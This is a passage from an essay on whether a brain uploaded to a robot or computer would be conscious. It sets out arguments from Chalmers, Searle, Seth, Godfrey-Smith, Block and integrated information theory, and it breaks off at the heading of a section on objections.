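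This depends on two assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Chalmers doubts this, but Mogensen thinks it likely because conscious animals evolved gradually from single cells. The other is holism, the view that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of one overall experience. If holism is false, a surgeon could replace all the neurons for vision first, and Joe might then be definitely conscious but blind without knowing it. Chalmers accepts a form of holism.

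Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot find. If they are right, one replacement would still end consciousness, but Mogensen argues that this need not be bizarre. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the sentence gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until no sentence is left. If experience is like the socks and brain activity is like the pencil marks, a vivid experience could disappear with one last small change.

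I find it difficult to imagine there being no fact about whether a person is watching a vivid basketball game or experiencing nothing. But Mogensen only has to show that someone with a biological theory of consciousness can describe the replacements without accepting that consciousness suddenly vanishes or that Joe is badly mistaken about his experience. I think he succeeds, and he can do this without showing that such a case ever occurs. Chalmers's argument is still a reason to prefer a theory on which chips can be conscious, because such a theory needs no special account of what happens halfway through the replacements, but the argument is not enough to make someone abandon a biological theory.

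### From many chips to one computer

Robot has about a hundred billion chips, each a physical object that acts on others. Sandberg and Bostrom's version of uploading instead ends with a computer that calculates what all those chips would do. A person could accept the whole argument about Robot and still doubt that it applies to the computer.

The doubt depends on the difference between two kinds of functionalism. According to *physical functionalism*, a conscious system needs physical parts that affect one another in the right pattern, whatever they are made of. According to *abstract functionalism*, calculating the pattern is enough, even if numbers stand in for the parts. For example, a NAND gate is an electronic component whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. A table on paper can list those outputs correctly, but it can't switch off a motor. Similarly, steel and feathered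 wings can both produce lift, but even a complete description of either wing can't.

Computational functionalism is abstract in this sense. Someone can reject it without believing that only living tissue can be conscious. A physical functionalist, for example, can refuse to accept that a calculation is conscious and still think that Robot is.

Chalmers tries to get from the many chips to the single computer by the same gradual method. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, each doing one neuron's job. One of them then takes over a neighbour's job as well, keeping a written record of each neuron's state. The merging continues until one person does all the work, using an enormous pile of notes. Chalmers thinks that if the system's causal organisation survives, even in marks on paper, the experience survives too. On his view, the experience belongs to the whole system, and the person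 doing the work need not share it.

The argument depends on whether merging the chips preserves their causal pattern. Before the merger, one chip acts directly on the chip next to it. Afterward, a processor reads a number for the first chip, calculates, and writes a new number for the second. A different first number would have led to a different second number, so in one sense the dependence survives. But the first number does nothing by itself, and a processor now handles every job in turn. A physical functionalist can say that this is a new causal pattern that merely represents the old one. Whether that view is right depends partly on what makes a computer run a given program, and replacing neurons does not settle that question.

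Chalmers could point out that Joe's reports would also stay the same during the mergers, so any fading would go unnoticed. But that reasoning can lead much further than he wants. Pelczar describes a version of Blockhead, a well-known imaginary machine, in which a computer runs an immense set of spreadsheets. It receives signals from a person's body by radio, finds the row for the body's current sensory state, sends the muscles the command written beside it, and opens the next sheet listed in that row. Someone has prepared the sheets so that the body behaves exactly as it would with its own brain. Yet nothing in the computer resembles the steps by which a brain reaches a decision.

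Most functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind. Pelczar disagrees, arguing that only a brain's inputs and outputs matter, and he uses a version of the dancing qualia argument to extend this to conscious experience. Chalmers doesn't have to accept this, because he relies on keeping the person's internal organisation the same and not just their behaviour. But then he cannot use unchanged behaviour to show that the mergers are harmless, and has to show that one computer keeps the organisation of all those chips.

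| System | Behaves like the brain | Goes through the same internal steps | What stands for each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the head | Yes | Yes | A chip that acts on other chips |
| One computer running a faithful program | Yes | Yes, as calculations | A record in memory |
| Blockhead | Yes | No | Nothing |

Abstract functionalists can accept the first two systems as conscious, and Pelczar's view would include all three. A physical functionalist can be confident only about the chips.

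The extra step makes the case for an ordinary upload weaker than the case for Robot. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that chips can duplicate neurons and, if they can, 80 per cent confident that experience would not fade unnoticed. She should then be at least 64 per cent confident that chips could keep her conscious. If she is also 80 per cent confident that merging the chips into one computer would do no harm, the minimum for the computer is about 51 per cent. These are minimums because an upload might be conscious for some other reason. The numbers are made up, but whatever numbers she chooses, this argument alone cannot make the case for the computer stronger than the case for Robot.

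### What a robot upload would get from the argument

If every premise holds, including the one about merging the chips, an upload in a robot would have the same kind of experience as the original brain would have had in the same state with the same inputs. If the robot's cameras and microphones sent the same signals as eyes and ears, the basketball game would look just as bright and sound just as loud. If the robot had infrared cameras, the game would look the way it would have looked to the original brain with those cameras connected.

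The robot would affect what the upload experienced but would not make it conscious. Chalmers allows the inputs to come from a virtual world, so the same program running on a desktop computer would also be conscious.

The argument applies only if the upload is a functional duplicate of the brain at whatever level of detail matters. It doesn't cover a program that has only learned to talk like the person, however convincing the program is. Even a good emulation might differ slightly from the original, and Chalmers's principle covers only exact duplicates. If consciousness depends on organisation, a small error would probably do little harm, since a living brain's organisation also changes a little whenever it learns something. But a model that left out serotonin and dopamine might be conscious and feel quite different from the inside, and we couldn't work out how different from the fading or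 dancing qualia arguments.

The argument also would not show that the upload was the person who was scanned, because Chalmers's perfect twin would have the same organisation and still be someone else.

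## Why living tissue might be needed

Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can resist Chalmers's argument about silicon chips, but she still has to explain what living tissue contributes that a program does not. Searle, who imagined a man going blind as chips replaced his brain and being unable to say so, called his own answer *biological naturalism*. The name now covers any view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that running a program does not reproduce. Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that it is not always clear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Anyone who hopes to live in a robot needs to know which property matters, because engineers could probably build some of the proposed ones into a machine but perhaps not others.

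### Searle on form and causal powers

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English and a supply of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and passes out the characters it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, handling symbols by their shape regardless of meaning, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He later made much the same argument about consciousness.

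He also discussed two changes that would turn the room into something like an upload in a robot. In the first, the symbols come from a robot's camera, and the ones he passes out drive its motors. Searle replies that he would still only be matching shapes, without even knowing that there was a robot. In the second, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines running it by working the valves of a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but he thinks that neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but not the brain's *causal powers*, meaning its ability to produce mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

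Many critics answer that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand. But the critics can say that his brain would then be running a second mind that he had no access to. The Chinese room, like Chalmers's story of one person doing every neuron's job, doesn't settle whether the whole system has a mind.

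The storm example also has a well-known reply, which is that a program simulating a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 really adds them. Seth accepts this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A simulation necessarily produces the real thing if that thing is a computation, but a storm is not a computation, because it involves water. Some defenders of uploading add that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person caught in it. Seth answers that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the question in dispute.

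As with the candle and the game of chess, each side can choose an example that suits it, but the examples don't show which one a mind resembles. Searle's case would be stronger if he could identify the causal powers that a program lacks, but he left that to science. He also accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would have a mind.

### Seth on staying alive

Seth thinks that experience arises from the way a living system regulates its own precarious body.

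He starts with perception. According to a family of theories called *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. What you see is the brain's best guess about what caused the signals.

Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and Seth thinks their main purpose is to control the body rather than to learn about it. When you stand up, for instance, your blood pressure has to rise for a moment or you will faint. He thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they are pleasant or unpleasant in a way that seeing a chair is not.

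Regulation also happens inside each cell. A neuron must keep itself alive while sending signals, and the two jobs may be hard to separate. Seth cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to keep harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up. A program could copy the timing of this firing, but it has no by-products to clear.

The last step connects perception to life itself through the *free energy principle*, a mathematical theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Let s be the signals that a creature receives and p(s) the probability of those signals according to its model of the world. The surprise of the signals is −ln p(s), which is large when they are improbable. A fish on a riverbank is receiving very surprising signals. The creature cannot calculate its surprise directly, but it can estimate a quantity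 F, the free energy, which is never smaller:

F ≥ −ln p(s).

An organism that keeps its free energy (F) low also keeps surprise low, and over time this is supposed to keep it in the narrow range of conditions in which it can survive. Under some further assumptions, F amounts to prediction error. The same mathematics therefore seems to describe both a brain perceiving and a cell holding itself together, and Seth suggests that in some physical sense the two may be the same process. Living cells are autopoietic, meaning that they produce and maintain themselves, whereas a computer does not make its own parts and its program's calculations do not keep it in existence.

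In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument that consciousness requires life, but he thinks the idea deserves to be taken seriously, partly because everything that most people agree is conscious is also alive. Klatzmann and Doerig point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) that all of these things also live on Earth, and nobody infers from this that consciousness is impossible elsewhere.

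The early steps of Seth's argument are more plausible than the last. If emotion is how bodily regulation feels, that explains why experience has a certain character and gives engineers a reason to provide an upload with something like a heartbeat. But it does not show that a system without such regulation would experience nothing. Seth needs the continuity between perception and metabolism to show that, and he acknowledges that researchers still dispute both the larger claims of the free energy principle and its relation to autopoiesis.

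In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025), himself a biological naturalist, criticizes this last step, arguing that animals do not act in order to reduce surprise. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in a den, ambushing passing prey. Staying there would keep his days predictable, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out into unfamiliar surroundings to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and a coral that picks the right moment will never find out that it did. Choosing well does not make its later sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception and prediction serve action, not the other way round. Seth could accept this and still maintain that experience depends on regulating a living body, but he would lose the mathematical link between the two.

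Seth also argues directly against uploading. People who hope to be uploaded usually want an extremely detailed model of their brain. Seth sees this as close to a contradiction, because we would need so much detail only if something besides computation mattered, and then the model would not contain the person, just as a weather forecaster's computer does not contain a hailstorm. But a detailed copy can be necessary even when only computation matters. Programs that let a modern computer play games written for an old console sometimes have to reproduce the timing of the original chips very closely, or the games go wrong. The console only computes, but a rough copy of it can still fail, and the same might be true of a brain.

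### Godfrey-Smith on brain rhythms

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) claims that what a brain does depends on what it is made of, so a computer does something different however we program it. He rejects the view, sometimes attributed to biological naturalists, that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and yet only the living one would be conscious.

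Godfrey-Smith's main example is electrical rhythm. Besides firing and releasing chemicals onto their neighbours, neurons take part in slower oscillations that spread across large areas of the brain as charged particles move back and forth through cell membranes. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these rhythms. The rhythms and the timing of neural firing influence each other, but he thinks the rhythms and the firing are partly distinct. He suggests that the rhythms may provide a background that organises and unifies the activity of separate cells. Ordinary experience includes a mood, a level of energy and the hum of a room as well as whatever we are attending to, and he thinks a large pattern that many influences modify at once is well suited to explaining this.

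The rhythms change between waking and sleep, under anaesthesia, and when a person concentrates. Similar links exist in flies, bees and octopuses. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell from one rhythm which object a fly was attending to. When they used a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make a less interesting object attractive, the rhythm changed accordingly. But a rhythm might accompany attention without contributing to it, like the hum of an old computer. Better evidence comes from studies in which an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised and people did better at memory tasks. This suggests that rhythms contribute to memory, but the studies didn't test whether they contribute to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith himself emphasises how uncertain this area is.

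A programmer could include the rhythms in an upload. Godfrey-Smith replies that the computer would then represent them without having them. He thinks this matters less for the firing of neurons, which a computer can reproduce with "a kind of physical reality". But in an ordinary computer, simulated firing and simulated rhythms are both changes to numbers in memory, so it is hard to see why one is more real than the other. His contrast fits *neuromorphic* chips better. These work more like nervous tissue, and some send physical pulses between elements, so they have real firing but lack the brain-wide rhythm.

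### Block on roles and realisers

Ned Block allows the possibility that Godfrey-Smith sets aside. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a computational role from the mechanism that fills it, its *realiser*. An AND gate, for example, gives an output only when both its inputs are on. An engineer can build one from transistors or water pipes, and both versions do the same computation. In a brain, the realisers are biological, with charged particles crossing membranes and chemicals crossing synapses. Computational functionalists assume that only the role matters for consciousness. Block's alternative is that the realiser matters too. If so, a program could fill every computational role in a person's brain and still feel nothing.

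He does not claim to have shown whether consciousness depends on roles or realisers. He points out a tension in how we judge other minds. A sophisticated machine looks like a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if we go by roles, but a worse one if we go by realisers. A bee has neurons but cannot hold a conversation, whereas an upload could talk about its childhood but would have no neurons. Anyone confident that both are conscious needs a reason to count roles in one case and realisers in the other, or to think that either is enough.

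Block doesn't identify a specific realiser that could be tested, so his proposal points to a gap in the argument for uploading more than it explains what an upload would lack.

### Programs that cannot leave their hardware

Some researchers accept that the mind is a kind of computation but doubt that anyone could move it. Ordinary software is in a sense immortal, because it can outlast any machine that runs it, but the hardware must use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed saving energy by giving up this immortality, an approach he called *mortal computation*. Manufacturers would make cheap hardware in which no two devices were quite alike, and each device would learn its task by exploiting its own quirks. What it learned would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the hardware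 failed.

Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the successful configurations relied on how close certain components were to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature. Thompson tried to get around the temperature problem by evolving his chips in fridges set to different temperatures. A circuit diagram would not have shown how to make these configurations work on another chip.

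The brain may be similar, since it uses little energy and the strength of each synapse has developed to suit the particular cells it connects. If the brain's computations are mortal, nobody could load them into a robot like a file. Hinton suggests passing on what a mortal system has learned by training new hardware to give the same answers as the old, including the same degrees of confidence in wrong answers. For a person, this would mean training a robot to respond as she does. But the robot could learn to give her answers through quite different internal steps, which would make it a simulation of her rather than an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions.

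The remaining option is to scan the quirks too and simulate them on an ordinary computer. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), the mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, so no ordinary computer could be conscious. Seth points out that on some versions of computational functionalism, a good enough simulation of a mortal computation would also be conscious, and an ordinary computer could run it, which would contradict Kleiner's conclusion. That conclusion could still hold if the simulation carries out a different computation that happens to have the same results, just as a pocket calculator and an abacus both get 5 from 2 and 3 by different steps. The reply that a simulated calculation is a calculation therefore works only if the program preserves whatever aspect of the brain's computing matters, and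 correct output alone would not show that it did.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru develop a related view, *biological computationalism*, in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025). They argue that brains compute in a way digital machines do not. Brains combine discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages and chemical concentrations. The brain's levels of organisation are also inseparable, which they explain as a way of saving energy.

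A condition that Seth discusses makes the idea of separable levels precise. Let x(t) be the complete physical state of a system and M(t) a coarser description of it, such as a list of which neurons are firing. The coarser level is self-contained if

P(M(t+1) | M(t), x(t)) = P(M(t+1) | M(t)),

so that once we know M, the finer details do not help us to predict what M will do next. Engineers design computers to meet this condition, and so a programmer can ignore the voltages in the chip. Evolution had no reason to design brains that way. If the condition fails at every level above single molecules, Sandberg and Bostrom were wrong to assume that a manageable level exists below which the details stop mattering.

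Klatzmann and Doerig argue, however, that a program might capture what matters about a brain without matching it from moment to moment. They compare the brain to the weather. A digital computer cannot follow the exact path of a continuous, chaotic system for long, because it rounds every number, but it can still reproduce the size and speed of hurricanes and the way they form. Sandberg and Bostrom don't require an exact match either, since they accept errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Milinkovic and Aru would have to show that consciousness depends on the continuous details in a way that hurricanes do not.

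### Which robots each view would rule out

None of these views is a reason to refuse a transfer that preserves the brain, since the living brain would keep its chemistry, rhythms and metabolism. As their defenders state them, none rules out every artificial mind, but they differ over what kind of machine could replace the brain.

| View | Upload on an ordinary digital computer | A machine that might do instead |
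|---|---|---|
| Searle | Ruled out | Any machine with the brain's causal powers, whatever they are |
| Seth | Very probably ruled out | One that is in some sense alive, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds |
| Godfrey-Smith | Probably ruled out | Non-living hardware with physical rhythms like the brain's |
| Block | Ruled out if the biological realiser is needed | None, unless engineers can copy the realiser |
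| Mortal computation | Ruled out if simulating the computation changes it | Hardware that learns to use its own quirks |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Probably ruled out | Non-living hardware that computes as the brain does |

Block's possibility comes closest to ruling out every robot upload, because the physical basis that experience requires might be something only living cells have. Seth's view is the only one in which it matters whether the robot maintains itself. A robot that finds its own charger, cools its circuits and avoids damage is regulating itself, and Seth accepts that physical robots could do this in non-biological ways. But it would not make its own parts, as autopoiesis requires. Someone who accepted only the first half of Seth's argument, that experience depends on regulating a body at risk, could allow that such a robot might have experience and reject only robots that do not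 look after themselves.

Even then, the upload would have to be at risk along with the robot. If its computer were in a distant vault, or the company kept a backup, the upload would lose very little when the robot ran out of power. On this version of Seth's view, the safety that attracts people to uploading is therefore a reason to doubt that the upload would feel anything.

A machine that could be conscious might also not be able to receive a particular person. If engineers built hardware with membranes and real rhythms, they would still have to give it one woman's memories and character. If its computations were mortal, the engineers could not copy in settings from her brain, because those settings suited her cells. They might make a new conscious being that behaved very much like her.

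### Does the difference make a difference?

Seth's article attracted a great deal of discussion, and the journal has published 50 commentaries with his response, as Seth announced on his website. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports several of them. One is by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who puts Seth's case into a simple form:

1. Only living systems can have some feature F.
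2. F is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

The feature could be mortal computation, the electrical fields around mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy), or autopoiesis. Dung objects that Seth gives no reason to believe the second premise for any of the three. Showing that a difference between brains and computers matters for experience is much harder than listing such differences.

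Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast may all be good at minimising free energy, and that people under anaesthesia digest food, fight infections and breathe without being conscious of it. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea similarly ask for evidence that Seth's features are present only when consciousness is.

This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't refute Seth, who claims only that life is necessary for consciousness. Unconscious things can also meet a necessary condition. A sleeping person's brain gets oxygen, for example, yet nobody stays conscious for long without it. Researchers usually study consciousness by comparing conscious brains with unconscious ones, and since both are alive, they can't learn from this method whether life is needed. They could learn that a particular rhythm is needed, because rhythms change while the brain stays alive, so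 Godfrey-Smith's version could more easily gain support.

The first premise is also doubtful. According to the same post, Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably are already. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, reviews Seth's other candidates and thinks engineers could soon build most or all of them into machines. Some companies already use predictive processing and the free energy principle in AI, neuromorphic chips run in continuous time, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of living and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

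Kleiner argues that biological naturalists face a dilemma. If they name a definite feature that consciousness requires, a machine may soon have it, and they will have to call the machine conscious. If they always choose whatever machines still lack, they are only revising their view to exclude machines. He suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description, of any mathematical kind, picks out what all conscious organisms have in common. Since engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, they could not make something conscious by building it to the right specification. This would rule out every upload, including one on neuromorphic hardware, because an upload is a machine built from a description of a brain. But the definition gives no reason to believe the claim and no mechanism to explain it.

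If consciousness needs a rhythm or a kind of self-repair that a machine can have, as the first side of the dilemma supposes, someone considering an upload can wait for a machine that has it.

### Fever, alcohol and injury

People usually remain conscious through a fever or a few drinks, even though both change the fine details of their cells. This suggests another reply to biological naturalists. If consciousness depended on those details, we would expect it to fail whenever they changed.

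Take a fever that raises the brain's temperature from 37 to 40 degrees. Many processes in nerve cells run two to three times as fast for every 10 degrees of warming. If Q is that factor, a rise of ΔT degrees multiplies their speed by

Q^(ΔT/10),

which for three degrees comes to between 1.23 and 1.39. Channels in the membranes of neurons all over the brain may therefore open and close a quarter to two fifths faster than usual. The patient feels dreadful and may become confused, but she is normally still conscious. After a stroke a person can lose millions of neurons, along with the ability to speak or to move an arm, and remain awake and aware.

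This is good evidence that consciousness does not depend on the exact speed of each channel or the exact concentration of each chemical. It counts against the claim that an emulation must fail because it rounds its numbers. It also suggests that the brain is much less delicate than Thompson's chips, some of which stopped working when the room got warmer. If the brain's computations are mortal, they must still be able to continue through a temperature change that affects every cell.

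The reply does not show that the program could leave out biology altogether, because a feverish or drunk brain still has a metabolism and electrical rhythms. Similarly, a wood fire can keep burning when the logs are damp or half of them are removed, but it still needs combustion. The reply is therefore strong against views that depend on microscopic precision, such as the claim that continuous quantities matter down to the last decimal place, but much weaker against Seth or Godfrey-Smith, who rely on general features of living tissue.

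A small dose of a simple anaesthetic can abolish consciousness. The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed that anaesthetics do this by disrupting mitochondria, which alters electrical fields that he thinks underlie feeling. If he is right, feeling would depend on a detail of cell biology. But anaesthetics also change how neurons communicate, so a functionalist can argue that they stop the computations that consciousness depends on. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a drug that altered the fields but not the signalling, or the reverse.

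### What evidence could show

Whether any experiment could settle the dispute depends on why living tissue is supposed to matter. Klatzmann and Doerig separate two possibilities. The first is that living tissue processes information in ways that nothing else can, which is roughly the view of Godfrey-Smith and of Milinkovic and Aru. The second, which Block raises, is that a machine could do all the same processing and still lack consciousness because of what it is made of.

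Klatzmann and Doerig argue that scientists can test the first idea but not the second. To test the first, researchers would name a biological feature, predict that people lose consciousness when it is absent and regain it when it returns, and show that no machine could have it. They say nobody has yet done all of this for any single feature. For example, experiments provide evidence that consciousness depends on how the branches of certain neurons combine signals, but nobody has shown that a chip couldn't combine them in the same way.

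Whether the second idea is true makes no difference to behaviour. Like Joe, a patient with a chip in place of part of her brain would go on making the same reports, and all experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on reports. Klatzmann and Doerig consider this more than a thought experiment. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who reported seeing simple shapes of light when researchers switched the electrodes on. If consciousness depends on the material, they say, we could never know whether the patient really saw anything.

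The example does not quite fit, because those electrodes stimulated living cortex and did not replace any of it. Even someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious has no special reason to distrust the patient. An upload, however, would have no living tissue left.

Klatzmann and Doerig grant that the untestable view could be true, but they object that it is useless to science because nobody could collect evidence for it. The same objection applies to its rival, since unchanged reports like Joe's are no evidence for either view. A scientist may reasonably set both claims aside, but a woman about to let technicians slice up her brain cannot, because she will lose everything if the untestable view is right.

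Seth says he is drawn to the idea that consciousness depends on the material of living things, but he allows that what looks like a property of the material might turn out to be a pattern of activity at a finer level. He has since worked with Google DeepMind researchers and others on a framework that treats views about material as restrictions on what can carry out a given kind of organisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) does not treat "being made of the right stuff" as a further level of organisation. Understood this way, the biological views are partly claims about engineering, and someone could refute them by building the organisation out of something else.

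Biological naturalism and computational functionalism might also both be wrong, as Klatzmann and Doerig point out. If physical functionalism is true, for example, the robot's computer would not need to be alive, but how its parts were connected could matter a great deal.

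## Whether the computer has the right causal structure

Someone can doubt that an upload would be conscious without believing that consciousness has anything to do with life. A physical functionalist, for example, could accept that a brain made of chips would be conscious but doubt that an ordinary computer has the right pattern of cause and effect. Integrated information theory, which Koch helped develop, is the most fully worked-out theory of what that pattern is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

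### Three gates and one processor

A logic gate is a component that switches on or off depending on its inputs. Suppose an engineer connects three gates, so that each takes the other two as its inputs. Gate A comes on if at least one of its inputs was on, B if both were, and C if exactly one was. All three update together at each tick of a clock:

A(t+1) = B(t) OR C(t)

B(t+1) = A(t) AND C(t)

C(t+1) = A(t) XOR B(t)

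With 1 for on and 0 for off, the network has eight possible states, and each leads to one other state or to itself.

| State now (A, B, C) | Next state (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 111 | 110 |

An ordinary processor can compute the same table. It keeps the three digits in memory cells a, b and c, and has three spare cells for results. For each tick of the network, it does the following:

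1. It reads b and c, works out OR, and writes the result in the first spare cell.
2. It reads a and c, works out AND, and writes the result in the second.
3. It reads a and b, works out XOR, and writes the result in the third.
4. It copies the spare cells into a, b and c.

Without the spare cells, the processor would write its first result straight into a, use that new value in steps 2 and 3, and go from 001 to 111 instead of the correct 100.

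The program preserves every way in which the gates' next state depends on their present one. For example, gates in state 000 stay in that state at the next tick, but if someone first switches gate B on, A and C come on at that tick and B goes off. Likewise, if someone writes a 1 in cell b before step 1 of the program, cells a, b and c end up as 101.

But the program does not keep the direct connections. Gate B is wired to gate A, whereas cell b affects cell a only when the processor reads b and writes to a. The processor also uses a single arithmetic circuit to do the work of all three gates. If the OR gate breaks, B and C still follow their own rules, but if the arithmetic circuit breaks, all three results may be wrong.

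The order of the steps also allows changes to have effects that they couldn't have in the network. Suppose the cells hold 000 and someone changes b to 1 between steps 2 and 3. The processor has used the old b for its first result but uses the new b for its third, so it produces 001. In the network, 000 leads to 000 and 010 leads to 101. Gate B sends the same signal to A and C, so changing B alone could not produce 001.

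Chalmers can treat the processor as an indirect link between the cells, like the radio links in Dennett's story, but a physical functionalist will not accept this. We need a theory of consciousness to decide who is right.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. Tononi starts from experience itself, whereas most researchers look for brain activity that accompanies consciousness. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, list five features that they think every experience has. An experience exists for its own subject, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has a structure. They then require the physical basis of an experience to have the same five features in its *cause-effect power*, its ability to affect itself and be affected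 by itself.

The requirement of unity leads to a measurement. Take a set of units S in its present state and cut some of the connections between its parts, so that noise replaces the signals. Let D be how much the cut changes what the present state determines about the set's own past and future. Leaving out several refinements, the integrated information of the set is

φ(S) = the smallest D that any cut can produce.

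If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the set is two or more separate things. When the three gates are in state 101, gate B will certainly be on at the next tick. B will be on only half the time if a coin toss replaces the signal from A, so cutting the wire from A to B makes a difference.

The requirement of definite limits determines which system is conscious. Many overlapping sets of units may have some integrated information, but only the set with the most is conscious. Tononi calls this set a *complex*. Its units may be large or small, whichever gives the most integrated information. Consciousness then belongs to the physical units whose causal powers over one another are hardest to break up. The structure of those powers is supposed to determine what the experience is like.

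Some facts about the brain fit the theory well. People can be conscious without a cerebellum, which consists of many separate modules in which signals flow mainly one way. During a seizure, neurons across the brain fire together, so the brain is unified but has few distinct states available, and patients may lose consciousness. The magnetic-pulse test that Koch describes also grew out of the theory. Marshall and colleagues count the test's success as a confirmed prediction of the theory, though they acknowledge that proponents of many newer theories claim to explain the same results.

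These findings support the claim that a conscious brain must be both unified and varied in its activity. They give much less support to the claim that consciousness *is* integrated cause-effect power, and the theory applies to computers only if that claim is true. A more distinctive prediction of the theory is that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if something prevented it from firing. Theories that tie consciousness to neural activity predict no such difference.

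### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a network of four units, each either on or off, and a computer that simulates it. The computer has 117 units, including a clock, registers that hold the simulated state, and a memory that holds the network's table of transitions. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step, but it reproduces the network's sequence of states for as long as both run.

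The computer and the four-unit network it simulates have very different causal structures. Marshall and colleagues report that the network forms a single complex with a rich structure for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a much simpler structure. When the researchers gave the network a different rule, its causal structure changed substantially. The computer simulated the new rule just as faithfully, but its structure stayed much the same.

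Marshall and colleagues also considered larger units, which matters because a defender of uploading might say that whole registers or circuits are the right units to analyze. The theory requires each large unit to be integrated in its own right, and the parts of the computer that meet this condition do not match the four simulated units. Bottlenecks in the design also prevent any large complex from forming.

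Findlay and colleagues argue that someone could enlarge this computer until it simulated any system, and its causal structure would still be simple and fragmented. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) makes a similar point about brain emulations. Real neurons are probably integrated enough to count as units, but the "virtual" neurons in a program are not. An emulation on an ordinary digital computer, however accurate, would therefore not have the original person's experience. Findlay and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that a computer could "possibly" simulate even our neurons without replicating our experience.

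Findlay and colleagues calculated what their theory implies and did not measure consciousness, so someone who doubts the theory has no reason to accept the result. But the calculation shows that the theory is incompatible with uploading a mind to a standard computer, whatever program the computer runs.

### Brain-like hardware

Integrated information theory does not rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. The theory could therefore lead to the same conclusion as Chalmers's about Robot, the system whose neurons are all separate chips.

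Neuromorphic hardware is the obvious candidate, but the term covers very different machines. BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, has physical circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons. SpiNNaker, developed in Manchester, uses a great many ordinary processors, each simulating many neurons one after another. On this theory, SpiNNaker has much the same problem as the processor with three memory cells.

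In 2025 Marshall and colleagues proposed to model a neuromorphic computer simulating another system, and to compare the computer's causal structure with that system's. They expect the hardware to have either hardly any integrated structure, a rich structure that matches the simulated system's, or a rich structure unrelated to it.

If that last result held for an upload, the robot would be conscious, but its experience would not be the one its program described. It might say it was enjoying a basketball game while it was experiencing something else entirely, or was in pain.

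There may be a practical reason to choose such hardware anyway. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* suggests that an ordinary computer might never run a human brain at normal speed, because a processor has to handle so many neurons in turn. A robot with such a slow brain could not react in time to catch a ball. But hardware could be fast enough without having the right causal structure.

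### Objections to the theory

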